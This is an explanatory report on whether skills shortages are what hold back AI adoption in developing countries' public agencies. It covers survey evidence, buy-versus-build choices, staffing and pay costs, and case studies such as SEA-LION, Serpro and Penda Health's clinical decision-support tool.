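In *Africa's AI Skills Readiness Revealed* (2025), SAP reported that 90% of the organisations it surveyed suffered harm from a lack of AI skills, such as delayed projects, failed innovation or work they could not take on. This figure is frequently repeated. SAP is a German company that sells business software, increasingly with AI built in, and training in how to use it. The respondents came from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, three of the continent's most developed technology markets, so they cannot represent African organisations in general, let alone a public hospital in Kumasi.

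Even if the 90% is accurate for those companies, it measures how many have a skills shortage, not how many are held back mainly by it. A firm that had one project delayed for lack of an engineer and five cancelled for lack of money would still be counted in the 90%. SAP also has a commercial interest in the subject, because customers who worry about missing expertise may buy courses or software that needs fewer specialists. The survey is still worth considering, but that interest is a reason not to base a city's training budget on it.

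Another software company, Zoho, sponsored a Kenyan survey that covered more than one obstacle. The Star (2025) reports that 43.2% of organisations cited financial limits and 40.9% cited untrained staff. The gap is too small to rank the two confidently. But 40.9% is far below 90%, most likely because the questions were worded differently.

Respondents in such surveys also tend to be unusually keen on AI. In the Zoho survey, 96% of organisations had begun to use it. allAfrica's *Four in Five Kenyan Organisations Surveyed Have No One Formally Responsible* (2026) reports a figure of 99% from a survey by the Kenya National Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which collected its 214 responses at a business summit and a cybersecurity summit. The World Bank's more representative sample of formal firms in India gave about 23%. Kenya and India differ, but people who attend a cybersecurity summit are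 not typical of organisations in either country.

### Electricity, money, data, demand and institutions

The case that electricity and internet access are the binding constraint is strongest outside the large cities. Fewer than half the people in low-income countries had electricity in 2023. About three-quarters of firms in Sub-Saharan Africa report power cuts, as do half of those in South Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean.

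City-level figures are harder to trust. Agbeyangi and Lukose put internet use in Africa at about 38% overall, 83% in urban areas and 48% in rural ones, which cannot all be right because an overall rate must lie between the urban and rural rates. The urban and rural figures are probably worldwide ones. Agbeyangi and Lukose also cite an estimate that 60% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa live within range of mobile broadband but do not use it, because of cost, low literacy or the lack of a suitable device. The price of a connection is therefore likely to matter more in a city than whether a network exists.

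Computing power is even scarcer. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and the World Bank considers only 5% of the region's data centres ready for AI. This is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to train a large model in Lagos, but it matters much less to a hospital that runs X-ray software on a device on site.

Money is the second of the two main obstacles firms name, and it can stop a deployment even where skills are plentiful. Some firms cannot get the foreign currency or credit card they need to pay an AI provider abroad. According to the World Bank, the most advanced firms can often work around this, but smaller ones cannot. *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) reports that 23.4% of firms in the Indian survey used AI but only 3.5% paid for software or subscriptions. That is about one in seven of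 the firms using AI, compared with more than half in the United States.

These figures could equally reflect weak demand. An Indian firm may use a free chatbot because it cannot afford the paid version, or because the free one does everything it wants. In the second case, neither cheaper subscriptions nor more engineers would change much. Data on pay and vacancies would help to distinguish weak demand from a skills shortage. In a shortage, vacancies stay open and pay rises. Graduates who have the skills but struggle to find work that uses them are a sign of weak demand.

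Data is the obstacle governments name most often, and there is good evidence beyond their own ratings that it is one. In Latin America and the Caribbean, two-thirds of experts in one survey said their government's information systems were still only partly digital. Better data made an AI tool useful at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court. After the court converted scanned documents into readable text, the tool could check in 5 seconds whether an appeal had wider legal importance, a task that used to take a civil servant 40 minutes.

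But this constraint may be easing. The World Bank cites a study in which generative AI digitised large tables at a fiftieth of the cost of traditional outsourcing and cut the share of tables with structural errors from 61.4% to 0.35%. A city that examined its archives in 2023 and decided against digitising them should probably reconsider.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) regards the barrier as human and institutional. This view agrees with part of the skills claim but adds managers, rules and incentives, which engineering courses do not provide. Ghana's remote-reading network, with its unpaid radiologists, is a good example, and the Pakistani trial also fits. The drawback of this view is that "institutional" can cover almost any failure in an organisation, so a planner needs to identify the particular rule or decision that stopped a deployment.

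The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that infrastructure, education, institutions and data are frequently all weak in the same place. Where an AI system needs all of them, fixing one may achieve nothing until the others are fixed too, so looking for a single binding constraint can mislead.

### A test that a city could run

A city can still learn a good deal in a few weeks by studying one planned deployment rather than AI in general. Suppose a health department wants X-ray software in 40 clinics, so it visits each one and records what is missing. The numbers below are invented.

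| What is missing | Clinics that lack it | Clinics that lack only this |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to run and check the system | 26 | 3 |
| Usable digital records | 23 | 7 |
| Money for running costs | 13 | 4 |
| Reliable power and internet | 5 | 1 |

Two clinics lack nothing they need to use the software, and 23 lack more than one thing. Fixing records alone would let seven more clinics use it, while providing staff alone would add only three. A survey that covered each obstacle separately would still rank staff first, because 26 clinics lack them. If another ten clinics lack only staff and records, fixing both would add 20. The department should therefore compare the costs of combined remedies as well as single ones.

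Next, the department should find out why the staff are missing. For each post, it can check whether the post exists, what it pays, how long it has been vacant, who applied and why any candidates turned it down. If qualified people took jobs at a bank instead, the problem is pay. If the civil service has no such job category, the obstacle is a rule. A skills shortage is a strong explanation only where the clinic offered roughly what a bank pays and still found nobody able to do the work. The department should also ask what clinics already spend on consultants, generators and private internet connections, to see which shortages cost them most.

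A small trial can then check the diagnosis. The department could digitise the records at the ten clinics that lack only staff and records, then lend a data engineer and a trained operator to five of them, chosen by lot. If four of those five were using the software after six months, compared with one of the other five, staff would look like the remaining constraint. With so few clinics, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The result would be too uncertain to justify a new university department, but probably good enough to justify lending staff to the other five clinics to see whether it repeats.

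## Choosing to buy, adapt or build, and staffing the choice

The number of specialists an agency lacks depends on what it is trying to do. A health department that buys finished X-ray software might be two people short, while one developing its own would need dozens more. *Governments as Users*, the chapter on the public sector in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, has a table for deciding how ambitious an agency's use of AI should be, with three stages of digital government as rows and the three levels of AI use as columns.

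| Stage the agency has reached | Adopt | Adapt | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: partly on paper, limited digital skills, weak oversight | Start here | Targeted pilots | Not recommended |
| Connected: established administrative systems, working online services, some capacity for oversight | Feasible | Start here | Rarely, with a strong case |
| Advanced: broad digital skills, well-governed data that systems can exchange, strong legal and technical controls | Feasible | Default for many high-value uses | Selective strategic investment only |

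An early-stage agency should start by adopting existing tools because this doesn't require a new kind of employee. Its staff can use a general AI tool to draft or translate documents under clear rules, or the agency can buy a proven product for one task, such as reading medical images. By using the product, the agency also learns which records need cleaning and how well the product performs locally, so it knows which skills it needs before hiring.

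Adapting is worthwhile for a connected agency because it already holds usable records. It might build a search tool for policy documents, or use standard software to build a risk score for tax audits. The World Bank reserves advancing for cases where no outside product fits, such as a national language model. Even then, it expects the agency to work with a research institute or private laboratory, and to set the requirements, commit the money and test the result.

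The stages of adopting, adapting and advancing apply to individual agencies rather than whole governments. Tax offices tend to have richer data and better infrastructure than local service offices or primary care clinics, so a city's revenue department might sensibly adapt a model while its clinics buy one as sold. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), which announced the report, presents the stages as a path for countries, which makes these differences between agencies easy to miss.

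The table has no numerical thresholds, so an ambitious department can easily rate itself "connected" when it is still "early". Politicians may encourage this, since a national language model or a new computing centre attracts more attention than a year spent cleaning records. A simple check is whether the department can assemble a few hundred past cases with known outcomes, as the Manila team did with its 641 X-rays. Without them, it cannot tell whether an adapted system is better than the original.

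### The options between buying and building

Most choices fall between buying a finished product and training a model from scratch. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options that demand progressively more of the agency's staff.

The easiest option is to pay a company for each use of a model that runs on the company's computers. The agency needs almost no hardware, but its data leaves the government's network. An agency can also license a private copy, which takes more work to set up but keeps sensitive records on approved servers.

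A third option is retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the agency's files for relevant passages and gives them to a purchased model, which bases its answer on them. The model doesn't need retraining, but someone has to keep the files accurate and up to date. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, uses a version of this to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on local examples, requires people who can prepare those examples and notice if the model gets worse at other tasks. Training a model from scratch requires the same skills, plus specialists in large computing systems, who are scarce everywhere.

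Most city agencies should probably go no further than retrieval for now. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot that Lu and colleagues describe as internally developed, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. They suggest that a dependable purchased model with controlled retrieval may be safer in such cases. New York can hire engineers far more easily than Kumasi can, so cities with fewer engineers should take its failure as a warning.

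*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), which is about firms, treats in-house capability as a threshold below which building with AI tools isn't viable, however attractive the price. But a firm that only buys may never acquire the skills to judge what it is buying. An agency therefore needs some technical staff even if it never intends to build anything.

### The smallest team that can own a system

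*Governments as Users* recommends that an agency define its minimum team before any system goes live, even if a supplier will run it. The team must be able to turn users' needs into requirements, judge the system's outputs, and understand how the model, the data and the interface connect. One capable person may cover two of these tasks.

The World Bank lists roles for each level but no headcounts, so the numbers here are rough estimates:

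- **Adopt:** a product manager, with part of the time of an IT officer and of someone who knows the service, such as a senior nurse. This is one or two full-time posts in total.
- **Adapt:** the same people plus a data engineer and a systems integrator. A small system needs three to six posts.
- **Advance:** all of these plus infrastructure specialists and subject experts. A language model can easily occupy several dozen people.

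These lists are relevant to the World Bank's claim that the shortage of digital talent is real "but frequently misdiagnosed", because governments seldom need AI researchers. If the claim is right, a new master's degree in machine learning would do little to help a city hospital.

There is decent evidence for the claim. Experts in the GSMA's African survey put evaluation, data engineering and practical deployment near the top of their list of gaps. Rich countries, which employ most of the world's leading AI researchers, also struggle to evaluate the AI they use. The OECD's *Adopting and Governing AI in Government* finds that only 10 of 36 member countries report measuring the impact of any government AI system, and only 11 audit systems after deployment. Having AI researchers in a country evidently doesn't mean its ministries have people who can evaluate AI, though some governments may avoid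 evaluation because they don't want to know the results.

The World Bank's own survey fits the claim less well, because more governments reported a lack of AI developers than a lack of staff able to use AI tools. The World Bank could take this as an example of the misdiagnosis, but a ministry that needed a data engineer to connect its records might well have correctly chosen the same answer.

The claim is therefore probably right about researchers, but the remaining posts may still be hard to fill. A city could test the diagnosis by listing which role, if any, was missing from each AI project that stalled last year.

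### How Singapore stopped training models from scratch

SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages, is a well-documented case of a public team that moved from building to adapting. AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, started the project after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. William Tjhi, one of the project's leaders, co-wrote *Buy versus Build an LLM*, so its account of the project is first-hand.

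The first version, released in late 2023, consisted of two small models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team trained both from scratch, mainly to learn how, and also because the licence of LLaMA-1, an open model from Meta, prohibited commercial use. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Computer Weekly that the team wanted a model people could use without worrying about copyright, and that Meta had not disclosed the data behind the later Llama 2.

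By the second version, companies had released more models under permissive licences. Frontier models had also grown so large that Lu and colleagues call training from scratch impractical for a government team restricted to legally usable data. The open models were still weak in languages such as Khmer, Burmese and Lao. The team therefore continued training existing models on regional text.

*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting one model from Meta and one from Google to Southeast Asian languages. The first stage of training used about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 55% were in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% in computer code. On eight rented Amazon servers, this stage took about six days for Meta's model and ten for Google's. It raised the average score of Google's model on a test of regional languages from 41.5 to 48.7.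 Further training on instructions and preferred answers took roughly another week for each model.

The saving is clearest for larger models. Customising the SEA-LION model with 70 billion parameters took about 76,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). Training Apertus, a Swiss public model of the same size, from scratch took about 6 million. Customising therefore used little more than 1% of the chip time, although the two teams used somewhat different chips and had different aims.

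The fourth version was smaller, at 27 billion parameters, because users in the region found large models expensive to run. The May 2026 release, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, starts from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained it further using only distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, and model merging.

Staff numbers did not fall in the same way. The 2025 paper has 31 authors, and the page for the 2026 model names a team of 41. Some may work only part-time, but adapting a language model for seven regional languages still takes a lot of people to collect text, check translations and write tests. For Lao and Khmer, the team found no high-quality evaluation data and had to create its own. Information about subjects such as rural farming was not online, so the project gathered it through field interviews.

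A city in a poorer country can still benefit from most of this work without repeating it. SEA-LION is free to download, and its licence permits commercial use. However, AI Singapore warns that the 2026 model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves the alignment to developers and users. A city that used it for a public chatbot would need staff able to test and restrict its answers.

Singapore's budget is harder to copy. The programme that funds SEA-LION and a sister project on speech has S$70 million (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). The results are also hard to judge. When a member of parliament asked which indicators the government used to measure success, the ministry for digital development mentioned the skills scientists and engineers had gained and organisations using the models, but gave no figures (MDDI, 2026).

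It's also unclear whether a team can skip the first stage. Lu and colleagues argue that delay creates "capability debt", because people learn to develop models by doing it and a late starter has more to catch up on. SEA-LION's staff had already trained two models when they began customising others, so their experience doesn't show how a team without that practice would do. Yet Lu and colleagues also advise governments with limited expertise to start from open models. That seems right for a city, which needs a working service more than experienced model builders.

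Comparable cases exist in developing countries, but they are reported in less detail. Partners in Thailand and Indonesia helped prepare data and train local variants of SEA-LION, and the Indonesian technology company GoTo has built applications on Singapore's models. Viet Nam combines domestic platforms with technology from foreign companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei, and works with Mila, a Canadian research institute, to develop local talent. Lu and colleagues present Viet Nam's approach as a middle way between buying and building, but they report neither staff numbers nor results, so the case is more an example of the strategy than evidence that it works.

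### From one post to a team and a budget

The number of people a service needs depends heavily on the hours it runs. A 40-hour week comes to 2,080 hours a year, but public holidays, leave, sickness and training can easily reduce that to about 1,700. A year has 8,760 hours, so covering one post day and night takes about 5.2 people (8,760 ÷ 1,700).

Vacancies add to the number of posts needed. If a fifth of posts fall vacant each year and each stays empty for six months, the agency loses a tenth of its staff time. It must then fund about 5.7 posts to keep one person on duty around the clock, as a flood-warning system or an emergency department may require. A screening clinic that opens ten hours a day, six days a week, needs only 3,120 hours of cover a year, or fewer than two people.

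Suppose a health department buys X-ray software for 40 clinics and sets its own thresholds, which puts it between adopting and adapting. It might employ the team below. The salaries are invented, and the data engineer's is the $1,800 a month used earlier for Nairobi. A real budget should use recent local job offers, because official pay scales show what the government pays, which may not be enough to fill the post.

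| Post | Full-time posts | Monthly full-time pay | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | 1 | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Data engineer | 1 | $1,800 | $21,600 |
| Systems integrator | 1 | $1,600 | $19,200 |
| Data analyst or epidemiologist | 0.5 | $1,400 | $8,400 |
| Senior radiologist, half a day a week | 0.1 | $3,000 | $3,600 |
| Support technicians | 2 | $800 | $19,200 |
| Total | 5.6 | | $96,000 |

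Pensions, insurance, equipment and training might add 25%, which would bring the total to $120,000 a year, or $3,000 per clinic. That total excludes the software licence, the X-ray machines and the radiographers. Round-the-clock support would take 5.2 technicians instead of two and raise the total by about a third, to $158,400.

The two technicians can cover for each other, but the data engineer has no backup. If an update breaks the connection to the image archive while the engineer is on leave, the clinics must wait for the engineer to return or pay the supplier to fix it.

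### Matching the bank's offer

Civil service pay scales make that engineer hard to keep. Suppose a bank offers 50% more, or $2,700 a month. Matching the offer would cost the department another $13,500 a year, including the 25% added on top of salary.

The alternative is to let the engineer leave and hire a contractor until a successor arrives. Six months of contract work at three times the engineer's salary costs $32,400. The department saves $13,500 on the empty post, so the net cost of the vacancy is $18,900. Matching the bank's offer costs $135,000 over ten years, about as much as seven such vacancies. Even if every engineer left after a year, the department would have fewer than seven vacancies in that time, so on these numbers the contractor is cheaper.

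That changes if no contractor is available and the system stops. The department would then spend about $46,500 over six months on the rest of the team, who would have little to do. Subtracting the salary saved on the vacant engineer's post leaves a loss of $33,000. A supplement that prevented about four such vacancies in ten years would nearly cover its cost, and this calculation leaves out the patients who go without screening. A supplement therefore makes most sense for the one or two posts on which the service depends, though colleagues on the ordinary pay scale may resent it.

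People also leave for reasons other than money. *Governments as Users* warns that governments can recruit good digital staff and then waste their skills by excluding them from decisions about purchases, system design and budgets. Giving engineers a say before signing a contract costs a department almost nothing.

### Brazil's gov.br and Serpro

Some governments avoid the ordinary pay scale by creating a separate digital agency that can set its own job categories and recruit faster. This agency can be a state-owned company, such as Serpro, Brazil's federal data-processing service. Serpro belongs entirely to the federal government and comes under the finance ministry, according to its annual governance letter, *Carta Anual de Políticas Públicas e Governança Corporativa*. TTR Data's *Serpro to hold public tender to hire around 600 analysts* puts its 2024 revenue at about €613 million.

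Brazil's federal government has also moved thousands of services onto one platform, gov.br, which has more than 156 million registered users. The World Bank presents it as an example of what qualified in-house teams can do when they have real ownership of a system. That is plausible, but the number of users is weak evidence for it, because people register to get the services they need and would probably do so even if contractors had built the platform.

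An employer of Serpro's size likely has advantages over a single ministry, because its engineers can change projects without leaving the public sector and several of them can learn the same system. A likely disadvantage is that ministries can become as dependent on a state company as on a private one.

A separate company must still follow some public hiring rules. Serpro planned to recruit about 600 technology analysts through a *concurso*, a competitive public examination (the "public tender" in TTR Data's headline). Such examinations protect against favouritism, but they take time and may reward people who are good at taking them.

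Brazil has also changed the rest of its civil service. The federal management ministry's review of 2023 to 2025 (MGI, 2025) covers restructured careers, a unified national entrance examination and shared services. SEDGG's *Catálogo de Soluções*, an official catalogue of services for federal bodies, includes the selection of professionals for digital transformation. Central help of this kind would suit a small agency with nobody qualified to interview a data engineer.

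A city can copy parts of this arrangement without founding a company. It could run one technical examination for all its departments, or place its scarce engineers in a single unit with its own job categories. It is uncertain whether these measures would keep engineers longer. *Governments as Users* recommends autonomous agencies but gives no turnover figures for Serpro or the gov.br teams, and the 600 new analysts could be replacing people who left or adding to the workforce.

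### Outside entry, bonds and shared teams

Another remedy is to let experienced people enter at a senior grade or on a fixed-term contract, rather than at the bottom of the scale. This suits a product manager, whose value comes mostly from having done the job before. But the department may lose everything this person knows when the contract ends, so it should pay for a few weeks of overlap with a successor, which costs little compared with a six-month vacancy.

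A bonding agreement requires an employee whose training the employer pays for to stay for a set period or repay some of the cost. Evidence on whether bonds keep digital staff seems scarce, but a higher salary elsewhere can quickly cover the repayment. Suppose the department pays $6,000 for a course and bonds the engineer for two years, with the debt falling evenly each month. After one year the engineer owes $3,000. A bank that pays $900 more a month covers the debt in less than four months, and it could also pay the debt itself. The bond recovers part of the department's money but does little to keep the engineer, and a stricter one might discourage good candidates from applying.

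Sharing staff looks more promising for cities. If four departments each need a data engineer two days a week, hiring separately creates four jobs that are hard to fill and leave the engineers underused. Together the departments need 1.6 engineers, so a shared team of two could serve all four with some time to spare, but the departments would have to agree on whose broken system to fix first.

*Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the Local Government Association, which represents councils in England, is taking a similar approach by coordinating joint trials of AI tools. Participants in the study pointed out that digital capacity varies widely between councils and that some would struggle to develop their own tools. *Governments as Users* suggests giving the technical work of data exchange to one capable team when skills are uneven across agencies. The same reasoning applies to a city that has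 engineers in its revenue department but none in its clinics.

The case for sharing grows with turnover. The SEA-LION project gives a rough indication of turnover among specialists. Of the 31 authors of its April 2025 paper, 25 appear in the team list for the May 2026 model. Author lists aren't personnel records, and some of the missing six may never have been employees. But if about a fifth of specialists left each year, a department with one data engineer would have a roughly even chance of losing that person within three years. If it had two engineers who made their decisions to leave independently, the chance of both leaving in the same year would be about 4%.

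## Using AI tools in place of missing specialists

The staffing estimates so far assume that each task needs a person trained to do it, but AI may be changing that. If software can write and repair other software, explain a fault to a technician or catch a clinician's mistake, a city could deploy AI with fewer specialists than estimated, and its shortage of data engineers would matter less.

### How AI could stretch the supply of skills

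The World Bank argues in its 2026 report that AI "expands the effective supply of skills". AI can take over some of the tasks in a job, and if it takes those that require the most expertise, people with less training can do the rest. Tasks can also move between jobs, as when a junior agricultural adviser uses an AI tool to identify a pest, which once required a trained agronomist. Both changes could happen much faster than training new specialists, which takes almost a decade for a physician. The World Bank expects the largest gains where the needed skills are scarcest, which would favour poor countries.

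The World Bank's list of jobs that may come to need less expertise includes several that AI systems depend on: software developers, applications programmers, database administrators and support technicians. The list is based on estimates of what generative AI could do rather than on whom employers hire, and the World Bank acknowledges that causal evidence is still developing.

The World Bank doubts that a larger pool of capable people would do much to lower what a hospital has to pay engineers when it competes with a bank for them. Cheaper software work could lead employers to want more of it, especially in developing countries, so pay might fall only a little or not at all.

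### Writing and repairing software

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that reads a project's files, writes and runs code, and corrects its own errors with little supervision. Current agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The World Bank cites research that found the length of task AI agents could complete doubled every seven months.

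The health department in the earlier cost estimate, which had X-ray software in 40 clinics, had one data engineer and no backup. Suppose an update breaks the connection to the image archive while the engineer is on leave. The systems integrator could give an AI agent the error messages and the software's documentation, and would have a good chance of repairing the connection the same day. The integrator could then check the repair by running a few hundred old images through the system and comparing the scores with those on file. For a small team, this backup may be worth more than extra speed. By the earlier estimate, a six-month vacancy that stopped the system would cost the department about $33,000, so keeping the system running through even one such vacancy would pay for a good deal of software.

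However, the scores could match even if the repair had left patients' records open to outsiders, so someone still has to understand what the agent changed. Attackers also have AI tools, which the World Bank says can cut the time needed to find and exploit an unknown flaw from days to a few minutes. Only six low-income countries have a computer security response team in the main international forum for such teams.

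The evidence on how much time these tools save is weaker than it looks. Britain's government gave its technical staff coding assistants, which are less independent than today's agents, for three months from November 2024. Users reported saving an average of 56 minutes per working day, or 28 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025).

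The World Bank's description of this as a randomised controlled trial looks doubtful. Neither that post nor the official page for the findings, the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025), mentions random assignment or a control group. Both describe surveys and usage data, and the 56 minutes is what users believed they had saved. These users may also have been keener than their colleagues, since staff redeemed just over 1,250 of the 2,500 licences available, according to *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, a press release from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT).

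Self-reported time savings do not always lead to more output. The World Bank describes a British trial of Microsoft's office assistant as randomised, and civil servants in it reported saving 26 minutes a day. However, the Government Digital Service says the data came from a user survey, feedback forms, focus groups and usage records. In a separate pilot of the same assistant at Britain's trade department, users noticed small time savings, but the evaluation found no evidence that these had raised productivity, as Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports. Drafting documents differs from coding, so these findings are mainly a reason for caution about self-reported savings.

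Even if the figure of 56 minutes a day is accurate, a small team benefits less than a large one. The saving is about an eighth of a 7.5-hour day, so an agency with eight programmers would gain the equivalent of a ninth programmer. A department with one engineer would gain an eighth of a post and still have nobody to cover for holidays. The saving is also worth less where pay is lower, so an assistant sold at one price worldwide is better value in London than in Nairobi. At the invented Nairobi cost of $2,250 a month, including the 25% added to salary, the saving is worth about $280 a month.

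Users in the British trial also left only 15% of the AI-generated code unedited, according to a security company's comment in IT Brief UK. Today's agents write better code, so that share and the time saved would probably both be larger now. But under the guidance that DSIT cites, developers should understand any code they produce with an assistant and take responsibility for it as if they had written every line, which is impossible in a department where nobody can read code.

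Brazil is the nearest equivalent among developing countries. The World Bank reports that AI coding tools helped federal digital teams deliver faster across 53 projects, with gains similar to Britain's. The Bank cites only the home page of Serpro, the state data-processing company, and gives no baseline or measure of time saved. The example shows that Brazilian public teams use these tools but provides little evidence of how much they gain.

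The World Bank sensibly concludes from both countries that AI tools should go first to the teams that already build and maintain digital services, because they can tell when not to trust the output. This conflicts somewhat with its argument that AI helps most where skills are scarcest, since a city without such a team may have to wait for the tools.

### Advice to shopkeepers and clinicians

A field experiment in Kenya directly tested whether AI helps stronger or weaker performers more, in running a business rather than in software. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 entrepreneurs and randomly gave half of them access to an AI business adviser through WhatsApp and the other half a standard business guide. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, with instructions to act as a Kenyan business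 mentor. The experiment measured revenues and profits over five months.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But entrepreneurs who had been doing well beforehand did just over 15% better with it, and those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. If the two groups were equal in size, the average gain would be about 3.5%, which is hard to detect because small shops' profits vary so much.

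Otis and colleagues found that the difference came from which pieces of advice people chose and how they carried them out, not from better questions or better answers. The researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, attributes it to judgement. For instance, cutting prices could help a shop with too much stock but ruin one with thin margins, and the adviser could not distinguish between the two.

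GPT-4 is several generations old. A current model might ask more about the business first and give advice that is harder to misapply, which could help weaker performers most. Still, both groups in Kenya received similar advice, so better-informed answers alone might not close the gap. Differences between subgroups are also less certain than an overall result. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, again reports no detectable average effect.

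A later experiment by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, who also worked on the Kenyan study, had more hopeful results. The researchers prompted some firms to look for uses of AI across more parts of the business, and according to the World Bank, those firms found more uses and performed better. Some of the judgement that separated the firms that did well in Kenya from those that did badly may therefore be teachable.

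Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied Penda's AI Consult tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool reads the patient's electronic record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must look at a red warning before continuing but can overrule it.

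Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians. The study compared the two groups across 39,849 visits, involving 106 clinicians in 15 clinics, and independent physicians judged the quality of care from the written records. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool |
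|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 36% | 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 55% | 48% |

These are useful gains, equal to one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. But the physicians still found treatment errors in nearly half the visits where clinicians had the tool, so it did not bring clinical officers up to the level of specialists.

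The effect on patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The physicians judged records rather than watching consultations, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes will reduce apparent errors even if care stays the same. The largest reduction was in history-taking, where notes matter most. Better notes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because clinicians with the tool also prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had reasons to want a good result.

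Even so, this is unusually good evidence for the field. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its impact on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

The result also depended on years of local work. Penda had used electronic records since 2017. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple programmed reminders that did not use AI. Together with other efforts, these raised compliance with guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version of AI Consult, in 2024, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then worked with its records supplier and its own clinical quality and IT teams to make the tool run automatically.

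Korom and colleagues describe hundreds of design decisions. Warnings that appeared when the patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had already explained the treatment. Too many red warnings about incomplete histories could have led clinicians to ignore all red warnings. In one version, acknowledging a warning could set off another. The tool's effect grew after the first weeks, when Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it.

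Easing a shortage of clinical expertise with AI Consult therefore took a good deal of product management, IT support and clinical leadership. Penda could supply these, but a public hospital with paper records would start roughly where Penda was before 2017. The extra work probably also explains why the clinicians did better than the shopkeepers. The clinicians got specific advice, based on Kenyan guidelines, as they were making decisions, and they had the training to judge it.

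### What still needs a person

AI reduces the work of building more than it reduces the other two kinds of work. An agent could do the calculation behind the Manila threshold in minutes. But someone would have to tell it that the laboratory could take only 30 referrals a day, and a clinician would still have to decide how many missed cases were acceptable.

AI tools also help with operating a system, though less evenly. They can explain an error message to a technician or detect that scores have started to rise. A radiographer still has to take the images, and someone needs the access rights to change a live system. Radiologists also have to keep checking samples for missed cases, since a second AI system might repeat the first one's mistakes.

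AI tools help least with auditing. Korom and colleagues had both AI models and physicians judge the visits. Ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors and a 19% reduction in diagnostic errors, whereas the physicians' ratings showed reductions of 13% and 16%. The model's ratings may have been right, but without the physicians nobody would have known about the disagreement. AI can write an auditor's statistical code, but it cannot supply laboratory-confirmed local cases or the freedom to publish a bad result.

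Some of this work will stay with people because the rules require it. Queiroz (2026) reports in *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas* that Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, made human supervision compulsory for its own AI systems in December 2026. Systems already in use or under development have 180 days to comply. Ten days before the policy was announced, a CGU audit found weaknesses in how the federal administration governs AI.

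AI tools will probably reduce the hours of programming a city needs more than the number of people it needs, because the minimum internal team is already so small that most of its members are there for their knowledge of the service or their authority to make decisions.

People who rely on these tools may also never learn to check them. The World Bank warns that overreliance can weaken critical thinking, and that education may suffer if people come to believe AI can do everything. At Penda, however, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it, which suggests they learned to avoid the errors. Much may depend on preparation. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* that a lack of training, rather than technology, held back the use of AI in two Brazilian public bodies. Gomes designed the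 training method used there, so the argument needs an independent test.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A department that uses an AI agent in place of an engineer avoids the risk that the engineer will leave for a bank, but it comes to depend on a foreign company that can raise its prices, change the model or withdraw it. Open models, which anyone can download and run, offer some protection, but the World Bank finds that their share of notable new releases has been falling since 2020.

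The effect of losing an AI subscription depends on what the AI does. Code that an agent has written keeps working, provided the department owns it and somebody understands it, though repairs would be slower. AI Consult needs a model for every visit, so it would stop at once.

Penda reduced this risk by giving instructions to a general model instead of training its own, so it can switch to another company's model fairly easily. The new model might still give red warnings in different cases, just as the updated X-ray software in Ho Chi Minh City gave different scores, so Penda would have to repeat its tests. Changing supplier therefore requires people who can test a system, which is one of the skills AI replaces least.

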